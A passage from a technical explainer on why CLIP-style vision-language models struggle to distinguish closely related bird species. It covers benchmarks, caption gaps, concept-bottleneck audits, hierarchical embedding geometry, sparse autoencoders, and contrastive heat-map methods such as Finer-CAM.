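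The older CLIP misidentifies the species in 43% of photographs, so an inability to tell species apart is a plausible explanation for many of its whole-bird maps. This explanation is much weaker for DFN5B. But DFN5B's overall figure doesn't show whether it can distinguish a particular pair of species, because its remaining errors are probably concentrated among close relatives.

Adding the word "bird" and a field-guide description of about 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the names lowered the two models' accuracies to 50.07% and 84.77%.

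Models that answer questions in words show where the difficulty begins. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, built FG-BMK, a benchmark of 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images. They asked one such model, InternVL3, about CUB birds at three levels of detail:

| Level | Wrong answers come from | Multiple choice | True or false |
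|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Other classes, such as insects | 99.76% | 99.77% |
| Genus | Other genera of birds | 90.75% | – |
| Species | Other species of the same genus | 61.18% | 62.48% |

Half of the true-or-false statements are true, so 62.48% isn't far above guessing. Results on questions about parts were also poor. InternVL3 chose the right eye colour 85% of the time, but the right wing colour only 30% and the right tail shape 10%. Species that share a genus often differ in details like these.

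In *Finer*, Kim and Ji (2024) found that GPT-4V always recognised the broad kind of thing in photographs from the iNaturalist collection but named the species only 19% of the time. The open model LLaVA-1.5 did so less than 2% of the time. GPT-4V's score rose to 53% when the researchers first had it list the visible attributes and then gave it that list with the question. Much of its difficulty evidently arose after the image was encoded.

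Newer models can still score very low. *RealBirdID* (2026) reports under 13% accuracy for models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on photographs that show enough to identify the species. The test was harsh because it asked both models a single open question, "What is the species of this bird?", with reasoning effort set to the minimum and no tools. Both models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

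The older GPT-4o and o4-mini score far higher in *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which reports 70.50% on CUB, against 54.19% for LaBo, a bottleneck model built on CLIP. However, the photographs differ, and CUB has only 200 possible answers, while an open question allows any bird in the world. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that such differences in test design explain many of the conflicting results in this field. Easy wrong options inflate multiple-choice scores, and discarding answers that don't match the class list lowers scores. FG-BMK's species questions are more useful here than an overall accuracy figure, because every wrong option is a close relative.

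### Information that the names don't reach

Image features may still distinguish a species when its name fails to identify it. Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from LLaVA's image encoder, a CLIP ViT-L/14, and it identified 79.77% of CUB birds correctly. Onda and colleagues measured 57.18%, about 23 points less, using species names with the same kind of encoder.

This gap overstates how much the names are at fault, because the classifier was trained on labelled CUB photographs and the names were used without any. The two figures also come from different papers, which may have used different image sizes and layers.

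*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) provides cleaner evidence by pairing each image encoder with text encoders of different sizes. As the text encoder grew, zero-shot accuracy first rose and then fell, most clearly on fine-grained tasks. Linear classifiers on the image features showed no such decline, so the features were still just as informative, but matching them to class names had become less accurate.

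Connecting images to text can also damage the features themselves. The classifier's accuracy on CUB fell from 79.77% to 73.17% after LLaVA's adapter converted the features into a form its language model could read. Yu and colleagues suspected that the adapter had learned from captions that were too general, so they retrained it on captions as specific as the objects in the images. Accuracy rose only to 75.06%. Kim and Ji had earlier seen accuracy drop at the same step on six collections.

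Drawing the heat map with the classifier's weights instead of a text embedding wouldn't by itself separate sibling concepts. Zhang and colleagues used such weights, and their maps for the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala were still nearly identical.

### What captions leave out

The contrastive loss gives a model little reason to connect species names to the right features. Suppose that a batch contains 1,000 captions, and that a model recognises birds perfectly but can't tell a Blue Grosbeak from a Grandala. If only one caption in the batch is about a bird, the model matches it correctly and the loss is close to 0. If the batch contains a caption for each species, the model gives both a probability of one half, and the loss for the image is

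$$-\log \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.69$$

If two closely related species appear together in one batch out of 100, confusing them adds an average of about 0.007 to the loss. A model that couldn't recognise birds at all and guessed among the 1,000 captions would have a loss of 6.9 in every batch, about a thousand times as much. Larger batches bring related species together more often, but this helps only if the captions name the species.

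Many captions don't name the species. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MS COCO of two photographs whose captions both describe a small bird on a branch. A text model gives the captions a cosine similarity of 0.97, while an image model gives the photographs −0.06. Learning the species in each photograph wouldn't help a model match the photographs to these captions. Captions also describe the whole scene, so even when one names the species, the model still has to learn that the wings matter.

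A vision-language model may fail to link images to the right words for a concept that never appears in its training captions. Gideoni and colleagues joined an image model and a language model that had separately learned common things such as pizzas and umbrellas. They kept both models fixed and trained only a connection between them on image-caption pairs, leaving out every pair that involved certain concepts. The system then retrieved the right text for photographs of the missing concepts 3.8% of the time, compared with 81.0% when training included them. In a much larger system based on LLaVA, which had to describe the photographs, the figures were 21.5% and 87.3%.

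CLIP trains both of its encoders together, so the experiment isn't an exact parallel. But it shows that a model can have a good visual representation of something and a word for it, yet still fail to connect the two. For a rare bird whose photographs mostly have captions like "small bird", that failure would produce the gap between linear classifiers and names.

Yu and colleagues found that species names were almost absent from LLaVA's training data. LLaVA's accuracy on true-or-false questions ranged from about 30% for some species to nearly 90% for others. After fine-tuning on a balanced set, it did well on all of them, which suggests that the species weren't inherently too hard to learn.

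Poor captions seem to harm the image encoder itself less. Yu and colleagues found that contrastive training produced better features for fine-grained tasks than training to generate text or reconstruct images. EVA-CLIP, another CLIP-style model, reached 88.95% on CUB with a linear classifier. A plausible reason is that matching each photograph to its own caption trains an encoder to keep many details, whether or not they have names.

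### Where bottleneck models get their accuracy

Concept bottleneck models predict a species from scores for named concepts, so those scores can be checked for the evidence behind a prediction. When the scores come from CLIP, they contain plenty of information about the species, but much of it is under the wrong concept names. Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that CLIP's scores for CUB's 312 concepts were only 24.43% accurate, but a linear classifier using those same scores identified 75.84% of the birds. CLIP also tended to assign the bird's main colour to other body parts.

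In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) investigated models that learn concepts from CUB's own labels instead of using CLIP. They first checked the labels. In the original collection, one annotator per photograph recorded what was visible. Later work usually keeps 112 of the 312 concepts and takes a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species gets identical labels. A photograph can then be labelled with a leg colour even if the bird's legs are not visible.

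The annotators' labels and the species-level labels agree in only about 82% of cases. A system that perfectly reproduced what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82% on the species-level labels, but standard bottleneck models score about 95%. They can only reach that score by recognising the species and filling in its typical concepts.

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the annotators' labels for each photograph, without the image. The best one identified the species 37.5% of the time. Typical bottleneck models exceed 70%, so much of their accuracy must come from information that isn't in these labels. Some of that information may be legitimate, such as an exact shade of blue that a yes-or-no label can't capture.

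To find the source, they limited how much of the image each concept score could use, then measured how well a linear classifier could recover the species from the scores.

| Area available to each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

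The drop from 72% to 43% is evidence that the cues are spread over the bird, but it isn't conclusive, because a small window also cuts off shapes and patterns that belong to the named part. The restricted models also use a different network design, and Saralajew and colleagues don't attribute the whole drop to window size.

Restricting the area didn't make the models use the right part of the bird either. With 33-pixel windows and species-level labels, the highest score for a head concept fell near the head 80% of the time, but for a body concept it fell near the body only 18% of the time. The models often used the head to predict concepts of the body, wings and tail. This makes sense if the head identifies the species best, because the species determines all the other labels. Training on labels for each photograph instead gave 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but only 8% for the tail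 and 4% for the legs.

Saralajew and colleagues then blurred body parts, much as in the test with the invented leads. In the 33-pixel model, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, and changed the predicted species in 49.4% of cases. Blurring another part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.135 and changed the species in 13.9% of cases. The model uses a local cue to identify the species but often links that cue to a concept named after a different part, so a sharp map for "brown wing" that highlighted the head would be faithful to the model.

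The concept embedding model, a popular variant, gives each concept a vector as well as a visible score, and uses the vectors to predict the species. Blurring the relevant part lowered the visible scores by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The visible scores did not reflect evidence that the prediction depended on. A heat map of the "brown wing" score would not show that evidence either, but a heat map of the species score might.

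Unlike CLIP, these models were trained to choose among 200 bird species, so CLIP may not rely on the head in the same way. Blurring the head and the wings in turn, and measuring how far CLIP's score for "Blue Grosbeak" stays above its score for "Grandala", would show which of the two parts it uses, if either.

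## What it means to disentangle a species from the kind it belongs to

A sparrow is a bird, so it isn't obvious what separating "sparrow" from "bird" should mean, even for a model that can tell sparrows from other birds. Removing everything that sparrows share with other birds leaves something that no longer represents a sparrow.

Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for being a bird, one for streaky brown markings and one for blue plumage. "Sparrow" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "Blue Grosbeak" is (0.8, 0, 0.6). Taking the bird coordinate out of "sparrow" and rescaling to length 1 leaves (0, 1, 0). Here is how the two versions of the query score three photographs:

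| Photograph | Image embedding | "Sparrow" | "Sparrow" without the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Blue Grosbeak | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Streaky tree bark | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The stripped query does not match the Grosbeak at all, but it matches tree bark better than it matches a sparrow. So it is useful only if something else has already established that the photograph shows a bird.

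### Directions, regions and effects

"Disentangled" can mean three things here, none of which guarantees the others. Two concepts have distinct directions if their vectors are at right angles. They have distinct regions if their heat maps highlight different places. They have distinct effects if some change to the image moves one concept's score without moving the other's in the same way.

Two queries can have distinct directions and still produce identical heat maps. Suppose the queries are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, but the image encoder gives every patch equal values in both coordinates, such as (0.7, 0.7) on the wing and (0.2, 0.2) on the sky. An encoder might do this if it had never seen the two features apart. Both queries then give each patch the same score, and any change to the photograph changes both scores equally.

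Heat maps can highlight distinct regions even when the model doesn't tell the concepts apart. Suppose "beak" and "tail" have nearly the same text embedding, and both scores depend on the whole bird. A program could run a part detector and crop one map to the front of the bird and the other to the back. The maps would look excellent, but hiding the beak would still lower both scores by the same amount.

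Distinct effects could occur alone if two species had the same shape but one was blue all over and the other green all over. Their names would overlap, and both heat maps would cover the whole bird because the colour does. Recolouring the photograph from blue to green would still raise the green species' score and lower the blue species' score. The model would therefore be telling the species apart, but a faithful heat map couldn't show this by highlighting a smaller area.

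A faithful heat map shows which parts of the image affect a concept's score, so the maps for two concepts should highlight different regions only when different regions affect their scores. Giving the concepts distinct embedding directions may help, but for a species and its parent concept, making the embeddings of the two names orthogonal would be the wrong goal.

### A bird plus something at right angles

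Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, propose a better one. They study language models, which choose the next word by comparing a vector $\lambda(x)$ for the text so far with a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$ in the vocabulary:

$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')}}$$

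The first step is to whiten the word vectors, which means shifting and stretching the space so that the vectors centre on zero and vary equally in every direction. The next step is to look in this space for a vector $\ell_w$ for each concept $w$ that has the same product with every word under the concept and a product of zero with every other word. For example, "cat" and "dog" should have the same product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, because they are equally animals. Adding $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to the text vector then makes animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds.

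From this requirement they prove that, if vectors of this kind exist and $z$ is a narrower concept within $w$,

$$\ell_w \cdot (\ell_z - \ell_w) = 0$$

The vector for "sparrow" is therefore the vector for "bird" plus a refinement at right angles to it. The invented embeddings already fit this pattern. The parent is (0.8, 0, 0), and the refinements are (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6).

In this geometry, the cosine between "sparrow" and "bird" is 0.8, and the cosine between the two species is 0.64. Even a perfectly organised text space would have this overlap between sibling names, which is the source of the ghost signal, so the overlap doesn't show that the space is badly organised. The refinement, or the difference between two siblings, should be at right angles to the parent. Here that difference is (0, 0.6, −0.6).

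### How good the evidence is

Park and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, using 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet. For the nouns, they estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for words within the concept and 0 for others, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. The cosine between a parent concept's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was also close to 0, but it was far from 0 when they replaced the parent with a random concept.

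They also shifted the text vector by the vector from "plant" to "animal", which multiplied the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170 on average. The odds of a mammal word over a reptile word barely changed on average, although for an individual pair of words they typically rose or fell by a factor of about three. This is mostly the same geometry measured again rather than a separate causal test, because the change in log-odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between the two word vectors, whatever the text.

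The LessWrong forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles are close to meaningless. Running an earlier version's code on nonsense categories made of unrelated objects, and on word vectors from an untrained model, produced the same pattern. Whitening pushes word vectors towards right angles with each other, and random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway.

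To see why that matters, take three word vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ of length 1, all at right angles, and invent a category for them. Under Park and colleagues' scaling, the category's vector is the average $(a+b+c)/3$. Its product with $a$ is 1/3, and so is its product with itself, so the formula holds exactly for a category that means nothing. (The post uses the sum instead of the average, which gives −2 rather than 0, but its conclusion survives the correction.)

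Averaging has a similar effect on any vectors at all. If a parent $p$ is the average of $n$ children $c_j$, then

$$\sum_j p\cdot(c_j - p) = p\cdot\Big(\sum_j c_j - n\,p\Big) = 0$$

Individual children can deviate from a right angle, but their deviations must cancel.

As a control in the version published in 2025, Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors among the words, which destroys their meaning, and the right angles remained. They then estimated each concept from its own independent 70% of the words, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The real vectors kept their right angles, while the cosines for the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2. This is decent evidence that meaning contributes to the right angles, although the full-data result shows that shared words alone can produce much of the pattern.

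*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) builds vectors from the single assumption that two words occur together less often the more steps separate them in WordNet. In the paper's taxonomy of organisms, each extra step cuts the association by about 71%. In these vectors too, the difference between a child and its parent is nearly at right angles to the parent, so the model may not need a special mechanism for hierarchies.

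Their theory also predicts that broad distinctions account for more variation than fine ones. After overall depth in the tree, the direction with the most variation separates plants from animals, the next ones separate birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finer distinctions follow. An embedding with few dimensions keeps only the directions with the most variation. If this holds for species, the difference between two sparrow species would be among the first distinctions lost.

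### Whether it carries over to CLIP

CLIP's contrastive loss has the same form as the formula for the next word, with the image embedding in place of the text so far and captions in place of words. The argument could therefore apply to CLIP, but the result can't hold for its text embeddings as they stand. They all have length 1, so for a parent $p$ and a child $c$ at an angle $\theta$,

$$p\cdot(c-p) = \cos\theta - 1$$

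This is zero only if the two embeddings are identical. "Bird" would have to be shorter than "sparrow".

Another problem with whitening CLIP's text space first is that the result would depend on which texts one picks. A language model has a fixed vocabulary to compute the whitening from, but CLIP accepts any text. With only the 200 CUB species names in a 512-dimensional space, whitening would put practically all the names at right angles, so even a meaningless grouping of them would pass the test.

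The language-model evidence also does not extend to species. Park and colleagues used only concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which includes "bird" but excludes "Blue Grosbeak". Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues point out in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) that the method can handle only single-token names.

The closest test on CLIP uses images. In *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) averaged CLIP's image embeddings for each ImageNet class, then averaged those to get embeddings for broader kinds. The difference between a child's embedding and its parent's was nearly perpendicular to the parent's, which wasn't the case when children were paired with random parents. But when a parent is the average of its children, the dot products between these differences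 and the parent average zero whatever the embeddings are. Only the small spread around zero is informative. Pairing children with random parents doesn't control for the averaging, but regrouping the classes at random and recomputing the averages would.

A later paper from the same group, *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Nguyen, Ding and colleagues, 2026), does examine CLIP's text embeddings, but with a weaker test. It tests whether each parent concept is closer to its own descendants than to concepts on other branches, by measuring the share of outside concepts that are as close to the parent as its most distant descendants (ignoring a few outliers). For averaged images, this share was 27% for raw pixels, 28% for an untrained CLIP encoder and 3% for a trained one. For text embeddings, many outside concepts were this close before training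 and few were afterwards.

One proposed explanation is that people caption the same photograph at different levels. A picture of a labrador may be captioned "labrador", "dog" or "animal", so the text embedding of "dog" moves towards the average of all dog pictures. The mathematical guarantee for this relies on conditions that the real encoders tested don't meet. But when researchers trained CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet, captions drawn from all levels gave the fewest violations in text. Captions that named only the narrowest class gave more, and violations stayed high when the researchers shuffled the broader names among photographs.

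This result is encouraging for kinds but is little evidence that the embeddings separate species. If "sparrow", "gull" and "Blue Grosbeak" all had exactly the same embedding as "bird", the parent "bird" would still have no violations. Text encoders may be worse than image encoders at separating species. Across 13 vision-language models, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, found that image encoders were better at telling classes apart, while text encoders matched human taxonomies better.

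### Why the data can't settle what is shared

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, without built-in assumptions, an algorithm cannot find the separate concepts from any number of unlabelled photographs.

Suppose two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$, each following a bell curve with the same spread, generate all the images. Now define

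$$z_1' = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

Each new factor mixes both old ones, but the new pair is also independent and has the same distribution. A generator that first undoes the mixing produces the same images from the new pair, so no one can tell from the images which pair is the real one.

The theorem extends this to any number of independent factors greater than one, whatever their individual distributions. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ with

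$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost all } u, \qquad P(z\le u) = P(f(z)\le u) \ \text{ for all } u$$

The first condition means that every new factor depends on every old one, and the second means that the distribution stays the same. The proof converts each factor so that it follows a bell curve, rotates the result and converts it back. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled ones without labels.

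The theorem doesn't strictly cover CLIP, which learns from captions, and the features of real birds are far from independent. But splitting a text embedding into a shared part and a specific part is ambiguous for a much simpler reason, which is that any vector is the sum of two others in infinitely many ways. A list of reference concepts removes the ambiguity by definition. The component of the embedding that lies in the span of the listed embeddings is treated as shared, and the residual as specific to the concept. Bilgiç and colleagues supply such a list and call its entries distractors.

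The choice of list makes a large difference. This is what remains of "sparrow", (0.8, 0.6, 0), with three different references:

| Reference concept | Its embedding | Residual of "sparrow" |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0) |
| Blue Grosbeak | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.288, 0.6, −0.384) |
| Streaky tree bark | (0, 1, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) |

What remains of "sparrow" depends on which concept is removed from it. Removing "bird" leaves the streaks. Removing "Blue Grosbeak" leaves the streaks, some of the bird and a penalty for blue. Removing "streaky tree bark" leaves only the bird, so the part that is supposed to be specific to "sparrow" lacks the streaks that distinguish a sparrow from other birds.

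### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders replace the list with a different assumption, that only a few concepts are active in any one input. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding $x$ as a combination of learned directions $d_k$, usually many more of them than $x$ has dimensions:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_k z_k d_k + b'$$

The number $z_k$ is how strongly feature $k$ is active. Training makes

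$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \mu\sum_k z_k$$

small. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, with weight $\mu$, rewards using few features. (Some versions simply keep a fixed number of the largest activations.) People then name the features by looking at the inputs that activate them most.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to CLIP's image encoder. The features responded to one recognisable thing more consistently than CLIP's own neurons did. One variant, the Matryoshka autoencoder, has nested groups of features, and the smallest group must reconstruct the embedding as well as it can by itself. On photographs from iNaturalist, features in smaller groups tended to match broader branches of the biological taxonomy. The researchers could also change what LLaVA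 wrote about a picture by changing the activation of a single feature, which is evidence that features have distinct effects. But a general match with the taxonomy doesn't show that any one feature separates two closely related species.

Taxonomies cause two well-known problems for sparse autoencoders. One is feature splitting, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues described in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). An autoencoder with more features may replace a single feature with several narrower ones, so "bird" might become "gull", "owl" and "songbird". The number of bird concepts the model appears to have therefore depends partly on how many features the researcher gave the autoencoder.

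The other is feature absorption, in which the feature for a broad concept does not activate on some examples of that concept because a narrower feature has taken over its role. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found features for a word's first letter that did not activate on some words beginning with that letter. For instance, a "starts with S" feature did not activate on "short", which had its own feature.

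The sparsity penalty causes this. The autoencoder can represent "sparrow" as 0.8 of a "bird" direction plus 0.6 of a "streaks" direction, for a total activation of 1.4. It can also learn the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and represent "sparrow" as that single feature with an activation of 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a smaller penalty. The "bird" feature then stays inactive on sparrows, so in effect it means "bird, but not a sparrow".

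If heat maps were made from these features for a photograph of a sparrow, the map for "bird" would be blank, while the map for "sparrow" would cover the whole bird, because most of the "sparrow" direction is still "bird".

Park and colleagues anticipated that features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" may be hard to separate because they point in similar directions, and that it would be cleaner to look for "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal". The HCEP method of Nguyen and colleagues does this with CLIP's image embeddings. It describes a cat as "animal", plus "mammal minus animal", plus "cat minus mammal", and searches downwards from the top of the tree, so it can't choose a narrow concept without its parents. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, it found the correct path through the tree more reliably than ordinary sparse coding did. However, people have to supply the taxonomy and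 enough labelled photographs to compute the averages, because the sparsity assumption can't provide that information.

### What a successful separation would have to do

1. **The species has to survive.** SpLiCE, a method that rewrites CLIP's embeddings as sparse mixtures of concept words, fails here. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, measured how well CLIP still classified images after the rewriting. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the score (a harmonic mean of two accuracies) fell from 0.693 to 0.389. On CUB, it fell from 0.474 to 0.070, a loss of 85%. Their own method explicitly trains the rewritten embeddings to preserve CLIP's comparisons, and it kept 0.465 on CUB. But in their ImageNet examples, giving that goal too much weight brought in concepts that had nothing to do with the picture.

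2. **The query still has to be about a bird.** With the stripped query (0, 1, 0), a photograph of a sparrow on a streaky tree trunk would be brightest on the trunk.

3. **The parent concept has to keep all its members.** If "sparrow" absorbs the bird direction, someone who queries a picture of a garden feeder for "bird" will miss the sparrows.

4. **The alternatives have to be explicit.** Streaks separate a sparrow from a Blue Grosbeak, but not from another streaky sparrow.

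5. **It has to work on the nearest siblings.** A text space in which all birds share one embedding would still separate birds from teapots.

6. **The highlighted region has to affect the score.** Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, show how it might not. They asked CLIP-style models what was in photographs of an object together with a piece of furniture. One OpenCLIP model named both things correctly in 65.7% of the photographs with the object near the centre, but in only 10.5% of those with it off to the side or underneath. Accuracy also fell towards the edges in artificial images that kept the object's size fixed. In their examples, other patches still attended to the off-centre object while the class token largely ignored it. A map computed from patch features could therefore outline a sparrow at the edge of the photograph that contributes almost nothing to the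 match score. Hiding that region would expose this.

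## Comparing names and removing what they share

If overlapping names cause part of the problem, the simplest remedy is to change the query rather than the model. CLIP's image encoder doesn't take the text as input, so changing the query vector is enough to change the heat map for the same photograph. Finer-CAM subtracts the score of a rival concept. Orthogonal Semantic Projection removes what a name shares with a list of other names, and CLIP feature surgery subtracts an average over all the classes in use. None of these methods requires training the model.

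These methods are more similar than their descriptions suggest. When the queries are text, each method subtracts a mixture of other embeddings from the embedding $y_c$, and the methods differ mainly in how they choose that mixture.

### Explaining the lead over a rival

Zhang and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM struggles with similar species because it explains the wrong thing. It explains the score of one species, and the blue body really does contribute to that score. Finer-CAM keeps the procedure but explains the lead over a similar species $d$, with an adjustable strength $\gamma$:

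$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial (S_c - \gamma S_d)}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

The second step holds because the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives. The rest is ordinary Grad-CAM with the new weights:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \big(\alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d\big) A^k\Big)$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is Grad-CAM, and with $\gamma = 1$ it explains the exact lead. The method needs only the rival's class weights or text embedding, not a photograph of it.

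In the earlier example of a photograph of invented bird A, A's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and B's is (0.8, 0, 0.6). The plain map for A is 0.8 on the body and 1.0 on the wing. For a linear method, explaining A's score minus 0.6 times B's score is the same as using the query A − 0.6B = (0.32, 0.6, −0.36), which gives 0.32 on the body and 0.76 on the wing. The body drops from 80% to 42% of the wing's brightness, so an outline drawn at half the maximum shrinks from the whole bird to the wing.

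At $\gamma = 1$, the body drops to 0 and the wing to 0.6. A larger $\gamma$ lowers the wing further, because the wing also looks somewhat like the rest of the bird, and at $\gamma = 2.5$ the wing reaches 0 too. On Birds-525, a dataset of 525 bird species, Zhang and colleagues found that the relative confidence drop peaked at $\gamma = 0.8$. They chose $\gamma = 0.6$ as the default.

By default, the method also compares the target with its three most similar classes and averages the weights. Because the averaging comes before the ReLU, this is equivalent to comparing the target with the average of those three classes. If a species differs from one of them in the wing and from another in the head, the map shows both differences, but each is weaker than it would be in a separate comparison.

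### Why subtracting finished maps isn't the same

Ordinary Grad-CAM applies a ReLU that discards the evidence against each species. Subtracting one species' map from the other's would be simpler, but it would miss that evidence.

In the earlier invented example, the Blue Grosbeak's body added 6 to the Blue Grosbeak score and 5 to the Grandala score, while its wings added 3 to the Blue Grosbeak score and subtracted 1 from the Grandala score. At $\gamma = 0.6$, Finer-CAM gives the wings 3 + 0.6 = 3.6 and the body 6 − 3 = 3. The finished Grandala map has a 0 on the wings instead of −1, so subtracting finished maps gives 3 for both regions, and the wings no longer stand out.

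The two procedures also differ where a region lowers both species' scores. Suppose a patch of leaves lowers the Grosbeak's score by 1 and the Grandala's by 4. Both finished maps are 0 there, and so is their difference. Finer-CAM gives −1 + 2.4 = 1.4 and highlights the leaves. This is correct for a map of what increases the Grosbeak's lead over the Grandala, but it would confuse readers who expected the map to show the Grosbeak itself.

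Zhang and colleagues show photographs on which the subtracted maps are noisy and Finer-CAM's have clean backgrounds.

### How much the comparison gains on real birds

These are the results for Grad-CAM on CUB, with a classifier trained on CLIP's image features:

| Measure | Grad-CAM | With Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Relative confidence drop, 5% of pixels masked | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| Relative confidence drop, 10% masked | 0.113 | 0.121 |
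| Energy-based pointing game | 0.582 | 0.629 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.024 | 0.024 |

The higher pointing-game score means only that less heat falls outside the bird's box, and the deletion score doesn't take sibling classes into account. The relative drop, which compares the target with a sibling, rose by about a tenth. Some of that rise was to be expected, because that sibling is normally among the classes that Finer-CAM subtracts.

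The gain is consistent, though. Zhang and colleagues tried three attribution methods on five collections of bird, car, aircraft and fish images, using image features from either CLIP or DINOv2. With 5% of the pixels masked, the relative drop rose in 29 of the 30 combinations. The exception was Score-CAM on Birds-525 with DINOv2, where it fell from 0.042 to 0.036.

Finer-CAM's failures often occurred when the classifier had named the wrong species. That may matter a lot on CUB, where the classifier using CLIP's features was 58.4% accurate, compared with 95.3% on Birds-525. The method also adds little when no other class closely resembles the target, because an unrelated class shares few features with the target and subtracting its score removes little.

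*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of these methods, accepts the main argument. It advises that an explanation for fine-grained classes should often show why the model predicted this class rather than the closest alternative.

### "Red epaulets" compared with "bird"

Finer-CAM also works with text queries, where the rival can be any phrase. When Zhang and colleagues used Grad-CAM to locate "red epaulets" in a photograph of a bird with red shoulder patches, the map was weak. When they subtracted "bird", the map highlighted the patches. This makes sense if the embedding of "red epaulets" contains much of "bird", since the phrase probably appeared in CLIP's training data mostly in captions about birds or uniforms.

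GEM locates whole objects well by changing how attention works inside CLIP. In similar examples, it still lit up the entire object when the query was a trait or a part. Better attention therefore didn't remove the need for a better query, at least in these examples.

They then used such maps to check a classifier. For a CUB species and its closest rival, they took the three attributes whose labels differed most. They drew a map for each attribute against "bird" and compared these with the classifier's map of the difference between the species. The classifier's map matched the crest in one case and the blue around the head in another. They suggest that if the maps disagree, the classifier may have learned something else, or the labels may be incomplete.

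A third possibility is that the attribute map is wrong. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that CLIP's scores for bird parts barely depend on whether the part is visible, so a text map for "crest" is an unreliable standard for judging a classifier. The attribute maps are also shown only as pictures and aren't scored against outlined parts.

### Projecting a name off a list of others

Finer-CAM makes the user choose how much of the rival to subtract. Orthogonal Semantic Projection, from Bilgiç and colleagues, computes the amount and can handle many reference concepts together. It uses orthogonal matching pursuit, a procedure from signal processing for describing a vector with a few entries from a long list:

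1. Start with the query's text embedding $y$ as the residual $r$.
2. Find the reference embedding $d_j$ with the largest $|r \cdot d_j|$ and add it to the selected set.
3. Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the selected embeddings, and recompute the residual as $r = y - D(D^\top D)^{-1}D^\top y$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has the chosen number of references, then rescale $r$ to length 1 and use it as the query.

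Step 3 starts again from $y$ because the references overlap. If the set contains "finch" and "sparrow", subtracting the projection onto each would remove their shared component twice. The inverse matrix corrects for that, and the residual is at right angles to every selected reference. The whole computation takes a few milliseconds.

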